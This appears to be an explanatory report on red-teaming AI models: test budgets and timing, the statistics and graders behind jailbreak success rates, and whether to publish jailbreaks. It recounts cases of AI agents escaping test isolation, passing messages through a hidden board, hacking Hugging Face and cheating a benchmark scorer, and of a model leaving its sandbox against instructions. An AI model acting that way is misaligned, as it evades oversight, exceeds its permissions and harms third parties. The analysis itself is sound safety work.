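Suppose a company has $100,000 to test a chatbot that answers questions about medicines in five languages. It might want to know whether the chatbot would help someone poison a relative without being caught. Or it might want to know what could go wrong for ordinary patients. With invented but plausible prices, the money could be divided like this:

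| | Would it help a poisoner? | What could go wrong for patients? |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists | $60,000 for 300 hours of toxicologists and skilled attackers | $25,000 for 125 hours of doctors and pharmacists, who check answers |
| Varied testers | $5,000 for 100 hours of native speakers, who try the attacks in the other languages | $55,000 for 220 patients and carers, who each spend five hours asking their own questions |
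| Machines | $25,000 to reword and repeat the specialists' attacks | $10,000 to see how widely each reported failure occurs |
| Support for testers, and retesting after repairs | $10,000 | $10,000 |

The toxicologists could tell the company whether a dose was lethal and whether a hospital would detect it, which 220 patients could not. But they would be unlikely to discover that the chatbot confuses two medicines with similar names when a carer misspells one of them in Tamil. To find that error, the company needs people who take the medicines and speak Tamil, and a pharmacist to notice that the answer is wrong.

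## When should a model be red-teamed?

The company with the medicines chatbot also has to decide when to spend its $100,000. If it tests a prototype in spring, its engineers have months to fix the problems testers find. But by launch they may have switched to a newer model, which would make many of the results out of date. If the company waits until the week before launch, testers can examine the version patients will use. By then it will have announced a launch date, and it will be tempted to call a serious flaw minor.

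No single date avoids this conflict, so it makes sense to spread the tests over the life of a model.

| Stage | What testers can learn | What the developer can still change | Tests that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Whom the plan could hurt, and how | Everything, including whether to build it | A review of the plan, with the people it affects |
| Training checkpoints (copies saved partway through training) | Which dangerous abilities and bad habits are growing | The training itself, and whether to continue | Capability and conduct tests |
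| First use inside the company | How the model behaves on long, real tasks | Permissions, monitoring and further training | Conduct and product tests |
| Release candidate | Whether something close to the final product resists attack | Filters, permissions and the launch date, but retraining is slow | Safeguard, product and exploratory tests |
| Launch | What real users and attackers do | Filters and account rules, but not copies of an open-weight model | Exploratory tests and bug bounties |
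| Later changes | Whether a change broke something that used to work | Usually the change itself | A repeat of the tests that the change affects |

### Before there is a model

Majumdar and colleagues want red-teaming to cover the whole process because many failures begin with decisions developers make before writing any code. They point to the US military, which trained officers after the September 11 attacks to challenge assumptions during planning.

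At the design stage, they would have a red team ask how people might rely on the system too much, how it will communicate uncertainty, and whether the planned oversight is sufficient. The makers of the medicines chatbot might decide that it should never calculate a child's dose, or that a pharmacist must be able to read its conversations. Both requirements are easier to build in from the start than to add later. When the team collects data, it should ask who is missing from the data and whether anyone could tamper with it. Even a retired system needs attention, because old records may contain private information and users may depend on functions that the replacement lacks.

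Majumdar and colleagues suggest good questions but present no trial showing that companies that ask them have fewer failures. They acknowledge that their proposal requires organisational changes and that methods from cybersecurity may not transfer fully to AI. Reviewing a plan also can't reveal behaviour that emerges only during training.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Tests on unfinished models can do harm even though nobody outside the company can use them. In July 2026, AI agents in an internal test at OpenAI escaped and attacked another company.

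OpenAI was measuring how well several models could hack, using ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into software to retrieve a hidden answer. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) said it had reduced the models' refusals and left off the filters that normally block high-risk cyber activity, because it wanted to estimate the models' maximum ability.

The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the problem to training. On May 12, an agent left a note for other agents in a shared system for installing software. Later that month, agents found a way to reach the internet through the same system and shared such methods with one another. An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled an outage of the system in early July didn't know that agents were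 using it as a message board. Staff rebuilt the system, which happened to erase the messages, and the tests resumed.

By July 8, the agents had a new message board. Over the next five days, they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, using previously unknown software flaws and login details they had found online. OpenAI later invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They identified 1,200 agents that had sent 70,000 messages, and 700 of these agents joined the attack, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). Some agents declined to take part, and one called the hacking "clearly unethical" in its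 reasoning.

OpenAI didn't know about the break-in for about a week. Hugging Face announced it on July 16, and the next day OpenAI asked the company, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on July 20.

OpenAI first said that the agents attacked Hugging Face to get the benchmark's solutions. The outside investigators found that the agents could already produce the answers by cheating, and that they attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could make the answers look legitimate. OpenAI now also says that most of the agents had the answers, and that its version of the scorer never checked how they got them. The attack therefore gained them nothing, and anyone who looked only at the scores could have mistaken cheating for skill.

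### Is testing before release early enough?

Testing before release would have been too late in this case. The research model that led the attack was never meant for release, so a rule that applied only to releases would not have covered it. The agents began leaving messages during training, nearly two months before the attack.

But earlier testing wouldn't necessarily have prevented the attack either, because the attack arose from a test. OpenAI needed stronger barriers around its models and someone to act on what the internal team saw in May.

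OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, the *Preparedness Framework*, shows why the right precautions can be hard to choose in advance. It requires safeguards before deployment if a model reaches a "High" threshold, and during development as well if it reaches a "Critical" one. OpenAI learns which threshold a model has reached partly by running tests like ExploitGym, so it may run the riskiest test before it knows what precautions that test needs. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, names Astra as the first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. An earlier assessment had found only that it might. A developer can avoid this problem by handling a new model as if it were at the highest level until tests show otherwise. This is expensive and will prove unnecessary for most models, but without it a developer may learn what precautions a test needed only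 after running it, as OpenAI did.

OpenAI has since moved some of its checks earlier. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the phase in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. In September, OpenAI also promised to let outside groups assess models during training, though Constantin's *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* (2026) noted that it named no partner and set no terms for access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced four partners in November: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. By early December, Apollo was complaining that OpenAI had narrowed its four-month pilot, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo may therefore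 be unable to determine whether the models could act against users, which would limit the value of its early access.

### Precautions for the tests themselves

A capability test needs a model that doesn't refuse, but testers can still monitor it closely. OpenAI had monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but they weren't running on this test. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, because the company improved its monitoring with hindsight. Still, the agents discussed their plans so openly that a weaker monitor might have caught them too.

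The instructions and software around a model also affect what it does. When OpenAI later repeated the benchmark with ChatGPT's standard instructions and software, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. Testing only in that setting might underestimate what an attacker could do with a stolen copy. A developer can test in both settings and use the strictest isolation for the version with the fewest safeguards.

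The tasks made the problem worse. Before the incident, 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some may be impossible. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had also let the agents use enormous amounts of reasoning, and they rarely gave up. Test designers should therefore limit the effort an agent can spend and accept "this can't be done" as an answer. OpenAI now rewards models in training for identifying broken tasks or stopping safely.

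Someone must also be able to stop a test quickly. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop, and that it also has teams of its models try to escape from its test environments. Soon after OpenAI introduced its new precautions, the isolation failed again when a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. This time the monitors caught it, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1.

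It's hard to say how common such escapes are. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that its experimental agents had escaped more than 80 times (Katz, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*). No court has tested that claim yet. Other developers run similar risks. Anthropic, for example, also tests its models on ExploitGym. The researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning told Gioino that AI companies have often not deployed safeguards on the models they use internally (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*).

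### First use inside the company

Employees can give a new model longer and more varied work than most tests do, often with access to company systems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed to work alone for very long periods. In one case, OpenAI told it to post its results only on the company's internal chat, but the rules of the public programming contest it was working on said to post them on a public website. Earlier models had given up, but this one spent an hour finding a way out of its isolated environment and then followed the contest's rules.

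OpenAI's existing tests hadn't caught such behaviour, so it paused access to the model. It built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows a whole series of actions instead of judging each one separately. It then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be of low severity. One of those was a command that timed out but would otherwise have shut down every program the model had permission to stop. Other companies might not call that low severity. The replay reused known failures, so it is weak evidence of how well the safeguards would catch new ones.

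OpenAI calls this approach iterative deployment. It gives a model to a few people, watches what happens, pauses if something goes wrong, and widens access after making repairs. OpenAI argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, and the case supports this. But a company can't always undo what a model does during this period. OpenAI quickly withdrew the public post, but other contestants had already copied the model's method. The copying was harmless, but a company also couldn't take back a leaked password or a customer's medical records.

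A compulsory waiting period would leave more time for testing before employees get access. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a developer register a digital fingerprint of each checkpoint with an auditor and then use it only for safety testing for at least 10 days, perhaps rising to 90. Training could continue in the meantime, since banning it would encourage developers to submit fewer checkpoints. The delay would help against failures that take days to appear. It wouldn't have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents were taking part in the kind of testing that the proposal allows. The proposal also doesn't settle how similar a tested checkpoint must be to the one that employees will use.

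These questions will matter more if companies keep their strongest models to themselves. In November, Mills (2026) reported in *AI employees sound alarm* that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

### The release candidate

Testing time is shortest just before a launch. According to *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (Chivers, 2025), the *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. The story relied on eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*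 (2025), and it concerns one company at one time. OpenAI says it has since held back models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed longer to meet its safety standards.

A short test can still be useful, because a program can make thousands of attacks overnight. Other tests can't be rushed. Active Site's novices needed eight weeks in the laboratory, where cells take time to grow. A company that allows only a week will probably get plenty of automated safeguard testing but hardly any evidence on uplift, unless it has already studied an earlier checkpoint.

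Readers need to know which version of a model the testers used. Anthropic's June 2026 system card, which reports its pre-release tests, covers both Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5, which only a few trusted partners can use. According to jc-aiwiki, an independent summary of the card, most of the results are for Mythos 5, so those results can't show how well Fable 5's safeguards work.

Developers can also save time by comparing a new model with an old one. In July 2026, Anthropic reasoned that Claude Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5, whose alignment risk it had assessed as very low, and that Opus 5 showed no new concerning alignment properties. This approach is sensible for a small upgrade, but any mistake in the first assessment carries over to the second. Anthropic has since raised its general estimate of alignment risk, which is a good reason to recheck conclusions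 that relied on the earlier estimate.

### When to test again

After launch, far more people use a model than tested it, and they do things the testers never thought of. The developer also keeps changing the product. For example, Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology filter within weeks of FAR.AI's test.

Majumdar and colleagues warn that a product's performance typically declines as the world becomes less like its training data, even if nobody changes the product. The medicines chatbot, for example, might keep recommending a drug after regulators withdraw it. Majumdar and colleagues add that many companies monitor only basic technical figures, and that frequent false alarms can lead staff to ignore real ones.

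An annual test would miss most of these changes, so it is better to test again after certain events. The company should agree on these triggers in advance and name someone who can stop the work when one occurs. The sightings at OpenAI in late May would have been such a trigger.

| Trigger | What to test |
|---|---|
| A training checkpoint is clearly more capable than the last one tested | Isolation and monitoring first, then capabilities and conduct |
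| Employees are about to start using a model | Conduct on long tasks, and whether the monitors catch bad actions |
| The release candidate differs from the version already tested | A sample of the earlier tests, and all of them if the results have moved |
| The product gets a new tool, data source or permission | The whole product, including prompt injection through the new route |
| The developer tightens or loosens a safeguard | Jailbreaks, and refusals of harmless requests |
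| Someone finds a new kind of attack | That attack and variations on it, in several languages |
| The product reaches a new country, language or group of users | Exploratory and participatory tests with those people |
| An incident or near miss occurs, even in a test | The same situation after repairs, and any earlier conclusion it calls into question |
| Six months pass without any of these | A short repeat of the main tests, with current attack methods and up-to-date facts |

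## What does a red-team result show?

A single successful attack proves that a flaw exists. If a tester gets a clinic's chatbot to reveal one patient's records, that one case is enough to show that it can happen. A week of failed attacks proves much less, because the flaw may be rare or the testers may not have been skilled enough to find it. Gray Swan reports that 4,508 people attacked 26 models in its public contests, and only 1,179 of them broke one. A developer that had hired one of the other 3,329 would have received a report of no successful attacks, on models that people broke 157,308 times in total. Many of the 3,329 probably gave up after a few messages, but a paid test can also be short.

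A successful attack also doesn't show how serious the flaw is. Software engineers have a shared scale for rating security bugs, and in November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, proposed something similar for jailbreaks. The proposed scale would grade a jailbreak by how much capability the attacker gains, how widely the jailbreak works and how easy it is to use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). A universal jailbreak that anyone can paste into a chat would presumably rate far above one that takes an expert a week and yields only a page of textbook material.

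### The arithmetic of attempts

Suppose testers attack a model 1,000 times and never succeed. The true success rate could still be above zero. If every attempt has the same chance *p* of succeeding, and no attempt affects another, the chance of 1,000 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰, which equals 5% when *p* is about 0.3%. At any higher rate, 1,000 straight failures would happen less than 5% of the time, so statisticians call 0.3% the 95% upper bound. As a rule of thumb, the bound is three divided by the number of attempts, so it is about 3% after 100 failed attempts with no successes.

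Attackers can also try many times. If each attempt has probability *p* of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 0.3% per attempt, that is 26% over 100 attempts. So 1,000 failures in a row don't rule out a one-in-four chance that at least one of the next 100 attempts will succeed.

The safeguard benchmarks in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* try jailbreaks of one or more messages and report the "chance of a break within one attempt". In November 2026, this chance was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra on requests for help with chemical weapons. Over 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one break would be about 51%.

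| Chance of success per attempt | Over 10 attempts | Over 50 | Over 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% (upper bound after 1,000 failures) | 3% | 14% | 26% |
| 1.4% (GPT-6.2 Astra, chemical) | 13% | 51% | 76% |
| 2.9% (GPT-6.2 Astra, biological) | 25% | 77% | 95% |
| 5.7% (Gemini 4 Neon, chemical) | 44% | 95% | Over 99% |

### Why real attackers don't fit the formula

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same independent chance of success, but people learn from their failures. They notice which wording came closest and change the rest. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) reports that a guard which had held a fixed attack's success rate near zero failed in roughly one episode in three once the attacker could adapt to it. Nasr and colleagues examined a defence against prompt injection that had let through only 2% of attacks on a fixed test, and their adaptive attack succeeded 96% of the time.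 A low success rate for a fixed list of attacks is therefore poor evidence of how a model will do against a person who keeps adjusting.

Differences between requests can also have the opposite effect and lower the risk. If nine out of ten forbidden requests never work on a model and the tenth works 14% of the time, the average success rate is still 1.4% per attempt. Someone who picks a new request at random each time has a 51% chance of a success within 50 attempts, as the formula predicts. But someone who wants one particular answer has only about a 10% chance, because their request probably never works. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) therefore gives separate formulas for the two attackers.

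A red-team result can depend on how many times each request is tried. In an experiment in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, researchers put 100 harmful requests to two Llama 2 models under 49 settings, some of which made the answers more random than others. A single attempt succeeded about 20% of the time under nearly all the settings, but the chance of at least one success in 49 attempts rose with the randomness, because more requests had a small chance of working instead of almost none. A developer that tried each request once would have thought these settings were equally safe.

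So the 51% for GPT-6.2 Astra is a useful warning about small percentages but not a useful forecast. It is probably too low for a skilled attacker who adapts, and too high for someone who repeats one request or whose account OpenAI bans after the tenth attempt.

### What makes a finding credible

Suppose a tester reports that a chatbot explained how to make a poison. Before acting on this, the developer needs to know which model was tested, when, with what safeguards and under what standing instructions. A product can keep its name while its defences change, as Claude Fable 5 did when Anthropic loosened its biology filter. Without these details, if someone later tries to reproduce the result and fails, nobody can tell whether that is because the developer has fixed the flaw.

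The tester should also repeat the attack and report how many runs succeeded. *The Great Pretender* (2026) contrasts two rules for scoring repeated attempts, one that counts a request as broken if any attempt works and one that requires all of them to work. If an attack works half the time and the tester runs it ten times, the first rule gives a success rate of 99.9% and the second gives 0.1%. The first rule fits the case of an attacker who needs only one answer, while the second is better for finding out whether a jailbreak is reliable.

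Repetition can reveal flaws that a single run misses. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, put 50 harmful requests to a small Llama 2 model without any jailbreak, and none succeeded. When they asked for 100 answers to each request, their stricter grader found a harmful answer to half of them. Some of the answers were incoherent or irrelevant, though, and repetition also gives a grader more chances to make a mistake. A grader that wrongly marks 1% of safe answers as harmful would flag at least one of 100 safe answers about 63% of the time.

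The choice of grader can greatly change a result. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight kinds of attack on three small open-weight models and graded the answers in three ways. One attack, translating requests into less common languages, succeeded 96.0% of the time according to a grader that only looked for typical refusal phrases, but 2.7% of the time according to a language model that judged whether the answers were specific and convincing. The researchers read one model's 50 final answers to this attack and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, without refusing it or helping with it.

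Readers can't adjust for the differences between graders by treating one as simply stricter than another. A third grader, a classifier trained on human preferences, gave 62.7% to the translation attack and zero to an attack that uses fictional scenarios, while the language model gave the fictional attack 37.3%. To find out which grader is right, people have to label a sample of the answers. They also need a clear definition of harm, or they may agree as little as Anthropic's crowd and reviewers did in 2022.

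Next, the developer should compare the answer with what the person could have found using a search engine or a weaker model. Feffer and colleagues explain that researchers ask models how to build a bomb because developers say their models should refuse, so an answer proves that the safeguards are brittle, whether or not anyone finds the answer itself alarming. If a chatbot gives a poison recipe that is in any library, the tester has found a real failure of the safeguards but hardly a new danger.

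Finally, someone should decide what result would count as too dangerous before seeing it, because a bad result is then harder to explain away. OpenAI had done this for cyberattacks. A model can reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold by finding unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and developing working attacks on them without human help, though words such as "many" and "well-protected" leave room for judgment. *Path to Astra* reports that Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark of such skills. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws and had experts run their own assessments. It concluded that Astra had reached the threshold.

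### Comparing rates from different studies

Even carefully measured success rates usually can't be ranked against each other. *Comparison requires valid measurement* describes researchers who reported that their new jailbreaking method succeeded 89% of the time and an older one 31%. The new method got 392 tries per request and counted as successful if its best answer passed, while the older one got only one try. With 392 tries, even a method with a 1% chance per try would succeed at least once about 98% of the time. The paper likens this comparison to a medical trial that measures survival after two years for one treatment and three years for the other.

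The paper also reports how often repetition alone works. When 160 unaltered requests were put to a Llama 2 model up to 50 times each, at a setting that makes answers very random, 83% succeeded at least once. In an earlier study that also allowed about 50 tries, the best of 17 jailbreaking methods reached 88% on that model. The two studies used different graders, so the five-point gap is unreliable, but anyone who presents a new jailbreak should show that it works better than repeating the unaltered request.

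Nguyen and colleagues found that such choices can reverse a ranking. Under their original settings, an attack that rewrites requests beat the fictional scenarios by 32 percentage points on one model. When they limited both attacks to five answers per request, the rewriting attack trailed by 50 points. They also reduced the number of separate searches the rewriting attack could run, so the limit on answers may not explain the whole reversal.

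Graders can make equally safe models look different, too. *Comparison requires valid measurement* describes two imaginary systems that both give harmful answers half the time, and a grader that judges 80% of each system's answers correctly. For the first system, the grader catches 76% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of safe ones, so the measured rate of harmful answers is 46%. For the second, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, so the measured rate is 60%. Graders' errors can also differ between real models. In one earlier study, graders often mistook a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models. Testers should therefore report a grader's errors for each model separately.

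The requests in a red-team test may not be harmful. A large comparison of jailbreaks reported success rates above 80% for political requests on two OpenAI models, although OpenAI prohibited political activities. *Comparison requires valid measurement* examines the ten requests behind this figure and judges that answering would clearly have broken OpenAI's policy in only one case. It considers seven borderline and two fine.

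The same problem can arise on a single website. Gray Swan's contests count each message from a participant as an attempt, while an attempt on its benchmarks can apparently be a whole conversation. Participants in the November 2026 contest broke GPT-6.1 Terra on 0.3% of attempts, and the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra on the chemical benchmark was 1.4%. The difference doesn't show that Terra is almost five times as safe, because the attackers and the targets also differed. Contestants can be highly motivated. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reported $300,000 in prize money for the relaunched contests.

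Ranking models is reasonable when one team tests every model with the same requests, attacks, number of tries and graders. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* meets most of these conditions, since FAR.AI tested all four models in the same way and measured what a working jailbreak would cost.

### Do results change decisions?

None of the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed stopped a release. They warn that red-teaming could become an "approval-stamping process", in which a company cites a test as assurance without saying what it found or fixed. This is why they raise the charge of "security theater", meaning measures that reassure people more than they protect them, though they don't consider the tests useless.

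The best reply to the charge is their own finding that all six exercises caught harmful behaviour that other methods had apparently missed. A company that abandoned red-teaming would probably know less about its models. But this doesn't fully answer the charge, because a test can find real flaws and still be theatre if the company would have released the model regardless of the results.

Counting cancelled releases is a crude way to measure whether companies act on red-team findings, because a company may fix a flaw in time or drop a model that the public never hears about. The Next Web reports that by 2024, OpenAI's internal tests had shown that extended questioning could get increasingly dangerous biological guidance out of ChatGPT. OpenAI kept releasing models, but it rated GPT-5 and the GPT-5.6 family as "High" risk in this area and added safeguards. It did respond to the finding, but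 it is less clear whether the response was enough. Hundreds of users later asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons, and experts judged some of the answers dangerously accurate. OpenAI banned the users' accounts.

Test results led OpenAI to delay parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks in the summer of 2026 while it strengthened the model's protections. On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built honeypots based on the attack on Hugging Face. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol targeted the surrounding security infrastructure in 56% of these tests, while Astra never did. A result of zero would still be consistent with a true rate of up to about 3% if OpenAI ran 100 tests, or about 14% if it ran 20.

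OpenAI then released the model with stricter isolation and other new protections, according to its *Safety overview*. The case shows that a threshold set in advance can delay a release. It is weaker evidence for the influence of red teams, because the delay followed capability tests and a serious incident at the company. Without that incident, OpenAI might have released the model sooner.

### How organisations treat their red teams

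*Organization Matters* draws on interviews with 17 people in China who carry out red-teaming, study it or work closely with it. Their accounts suggest that managers sometimes prefer clean results, which is another reason to distrust them. One tester recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise, his boss hinted that the "blue team", the staff defending the product, should win to avoid trouble later.

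Another tester's team got into a weather prediction system through a back door, paused the sensors that fed the AI, and generated false reports of weather disasters. Managers at first thought the reports might make good material for social media, but then became furious and ordered the team to stop. The defenders couldn't repair the flaw because it was in the system's basic design. Most interviewees said that testing began only after the software was finished, when this kind of flaw is most expensive to fix.

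The researchers call such pushback "resistance". They use "inertia" for cases where testers find little because of how they work. For example, a tester who knows how colleagues trained a model tends to look for the flaws they have already thought of. One red team had instructions to avoid attacks already documented online, since the engineers would have fixed those. This is risky because a later update can bring an old flaw back.

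A third pattern, called "mediocracy", is doing just enough to avoid punishment. An engineer at an online shopping company said it wouldn't be the least compliant company in AI safety, but would aim to be "the second least". One outside expert received a government list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether a chatbot would repeat them. A test like this can show that a chatbot avoids the listed terms, but it doesn't cover unlisted harms.

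Red teams also tended to have little power. In one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. People in that position might not insist on a finding that delays a launch.

Accounts from seventeen people can't show how common these experiences are. The researchers recruited many of them through other participants, more than half had under a year's experience, and companies elsewhere may behave differently. Not every account was bad. A team testing a therapy chatbot arranged for a human counsellor to help when a user showed signs of distress.

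In another case, the pressure to improve came from outside. A tester of an app for trying on clothes and make-up said its early results fell short of the standards for release on Apple's App Store. Her colleagues joked that the product director and the red team were always on opposite sides, but more lenient testing would not have helped the director get the app into the store.

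## Does publishing a finding help attackers or defenders more?

Someone who finds a jailbreak can report it privately to the developer, publish it, or do both. Publication gives the same information to people who want to repair the flaw and people who want to use it. Who gains more depends mostly on how soon a repair would follow and how soon attackers would have found the flaw anyway. Security researchers usually publish software flaws, at least after giving the maker time to fix them, but it's much less clear that this practice suits AI.

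### The case for publishing

Publicity gives a reluctant developer a reason to act quickly, because a public report is harder to ignore than a private one. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper (2026) argues that people who find dangerous flaws in frontier models have nowhere safe to report them. His co-author, Adam Gleave, leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release. They write that even with these contacts, FAR.AI finds that developers dispute how serious a finding is, decide alone when to update their safeguards, and don't guarantee that they will act.

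Publication also lets users protect themselves. A company choosing a model can learn from FAR.AI's leaderboard which ones are cheap to jailbreak. In software, a warning can help users even before they install a fix. When researchers revealed a serious flaw in the programming language Java in November 2026, companies that couldn't update immediately could turn off the faulty part with a single setting, according to Kershaw (2026) in *This Week In Security*.

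Other researchers can check an attack only if they know what it was. Nguyen and colleagues ran an attack themselves and showed how much its success rate depended on the grader. Outside researchers could not have discovered this if the attack's inventors had published only a success rate.

A flaw in one model often exists in others. For example, the attacks on agents that Dziemian and colleagues collected from Claude Opus 4.5 often worked on the other models too. A private report to Anthropic would not have helped those models' users. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel (2025) call for shared infrastructure for reporting and coordination, which could warn every developer without alerting the public. Without such a channel, publication is the simplest way to reach all developers.

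### The case for restraint

An expert may need weeks to find a universal jailbreak, but using it may only require copying and pasting. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) proposes rating a jailbreak's severity partly by how easily someone could obtain it, with high scores for techniques already widely known and available online. Publishing a secret jailbreak would therefore raise its severity rating, even though the model hasn't changed. Lee's *No Safety Without Standards* (2024) compares the problem to research on biological hazards. The biologist Kevin Esvelt has described that field as a tragedy of the commons, in which unrestricted sharing puts everyone at risk.

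Publication helps defenders most when they can repair the flaw, and repairs to AI models tend to be incomplete. In June 2026, the US government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards against cyber misuse. Anthropic suspended the model because of a government order and had a new classifier ready in less than three weeks. The classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. This flaw wasn't very dangerous, since several weaker models could find the same software vulnerabilities as Fable 5. But Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so a developer under pressure may only be able to repair a flaw partially.

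A developer may be unable to repair an open-weight model after releasing it. When OpenAI released its GPT-OSS models in August 2025, it offered $500,000 in a challenge to find and report new risks. Dataconomy's *new openai models are jailbreaked on day 1* (2025) reported that Pliny the Liberator, a well-known jailbreaker, instead announced publicly that he had broken the models. OpenAI could use such a finding only to improve its next model. Publishing the jailbreak probably does less harm than it seems to, because anyone with a copy of the model can also retrain it to refuse less.

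When models share weaknesses, a warning about one is more useful to the developers of others, but a published attack is also more dangerous. If a researcher gives only one company time to repair its model before publishing, the attack may still work on a competitor's model if its developers learn of the attack only from the news.

Researchers sometimes describe an attack in a paper but withhold the code. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes software that turned 30 attack papers into working tests, taking about 28 minutes each on average. Such software lets defenders check their models against new attacks much sooner, but it also means that withholding the code delays attackers less.

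### Shevlane and Dafoe's framework

In February 2019, OpenAI decided not to release the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It called its gradual release "an experiment in responsible disclosure", borrowing a term from computer security. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt the model and published their version to show that a malicious person could do the same. One of them objected that OpenAI was waiting several months, while people who find software flaws often wait only about a month before publishing them.

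Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked whether arguments from software hold for AI research. Their method is to estimate whether a publication adds more to attackers' ability to do harm or to defenders' ability to prevent it.

For attackers, Shevlane and Dafoe first consider "counterfactual possession", which means getting the knowledge even without the publication. Attackers might discover it themselves or hear it from one another. Researchers often argue that if they don't publish, another group soon will. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this excuse and advise researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

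They also ask whether attackers could understand and apply the knowledge. Some publications contain everything an attacker needs, while others supply one part of a long and expensive job. The people who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. For a jailbreak that anyone can paste into a chat, this zone includes complete beginners.

Defenders may also have known about the problem already, or be unable to use what they learn. How much publication helps them depends on how many more people will work on a solution, whether a good one exists, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it.

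Shevlane and Dafoe were writing about AI research in general and didn't discuss jailbreaks of chatbots. Applied to red-team findings, their questions might get these answers:

| | Typical software flaw | Jailbreak of a model on the developer's servers | Jailbreak of an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would attackers get it anyway? | Often, because there are many flaws to find | Probably, if the model is easy to jailbreak; less likely if it is well defended | Probably, and they can also retrain the model |
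| Can a beginner use it? | Only with ready-made attack code | Yes, if it is text to paste | Yes, if it is text to paste |
| Does a good repair exist? | Usually | Often only a partial one, which may block harmless requests | Only for future versions |
| Does the repair reach everyone? | After each user installs it | Yes, as soon as the developer makes it | No |

In this framework, publishing a software flaw tends to help defenders because software makers can often write a patch within weeks that removes the flaw, and automatic updates distribute the patch. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with locks. In 2003, a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which would have meant changing locks by hand all over the world. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, although he had followed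 the customs of computer security.

Nuclear engineering is an even clearer case for secrecy. If India and Pakistan had both received research on enriching uranium in the 1960s, each would have become better able to destroy the other's cities but hardly any better at protecting its own, because knowing how to design a centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a bunker.

Shevlane and Dafoe think much AI research is closer to locks than to software, because AI can exploit social habits. Criminals had recently used an artificial voice to impersonate a company's chief executive on the telephone. People recognise one another by voice, and no software update can change that. Detection software helps only up to a point, since attackers can train their systems to evade it and companies may not want to monitor every call. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would make misuse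 worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

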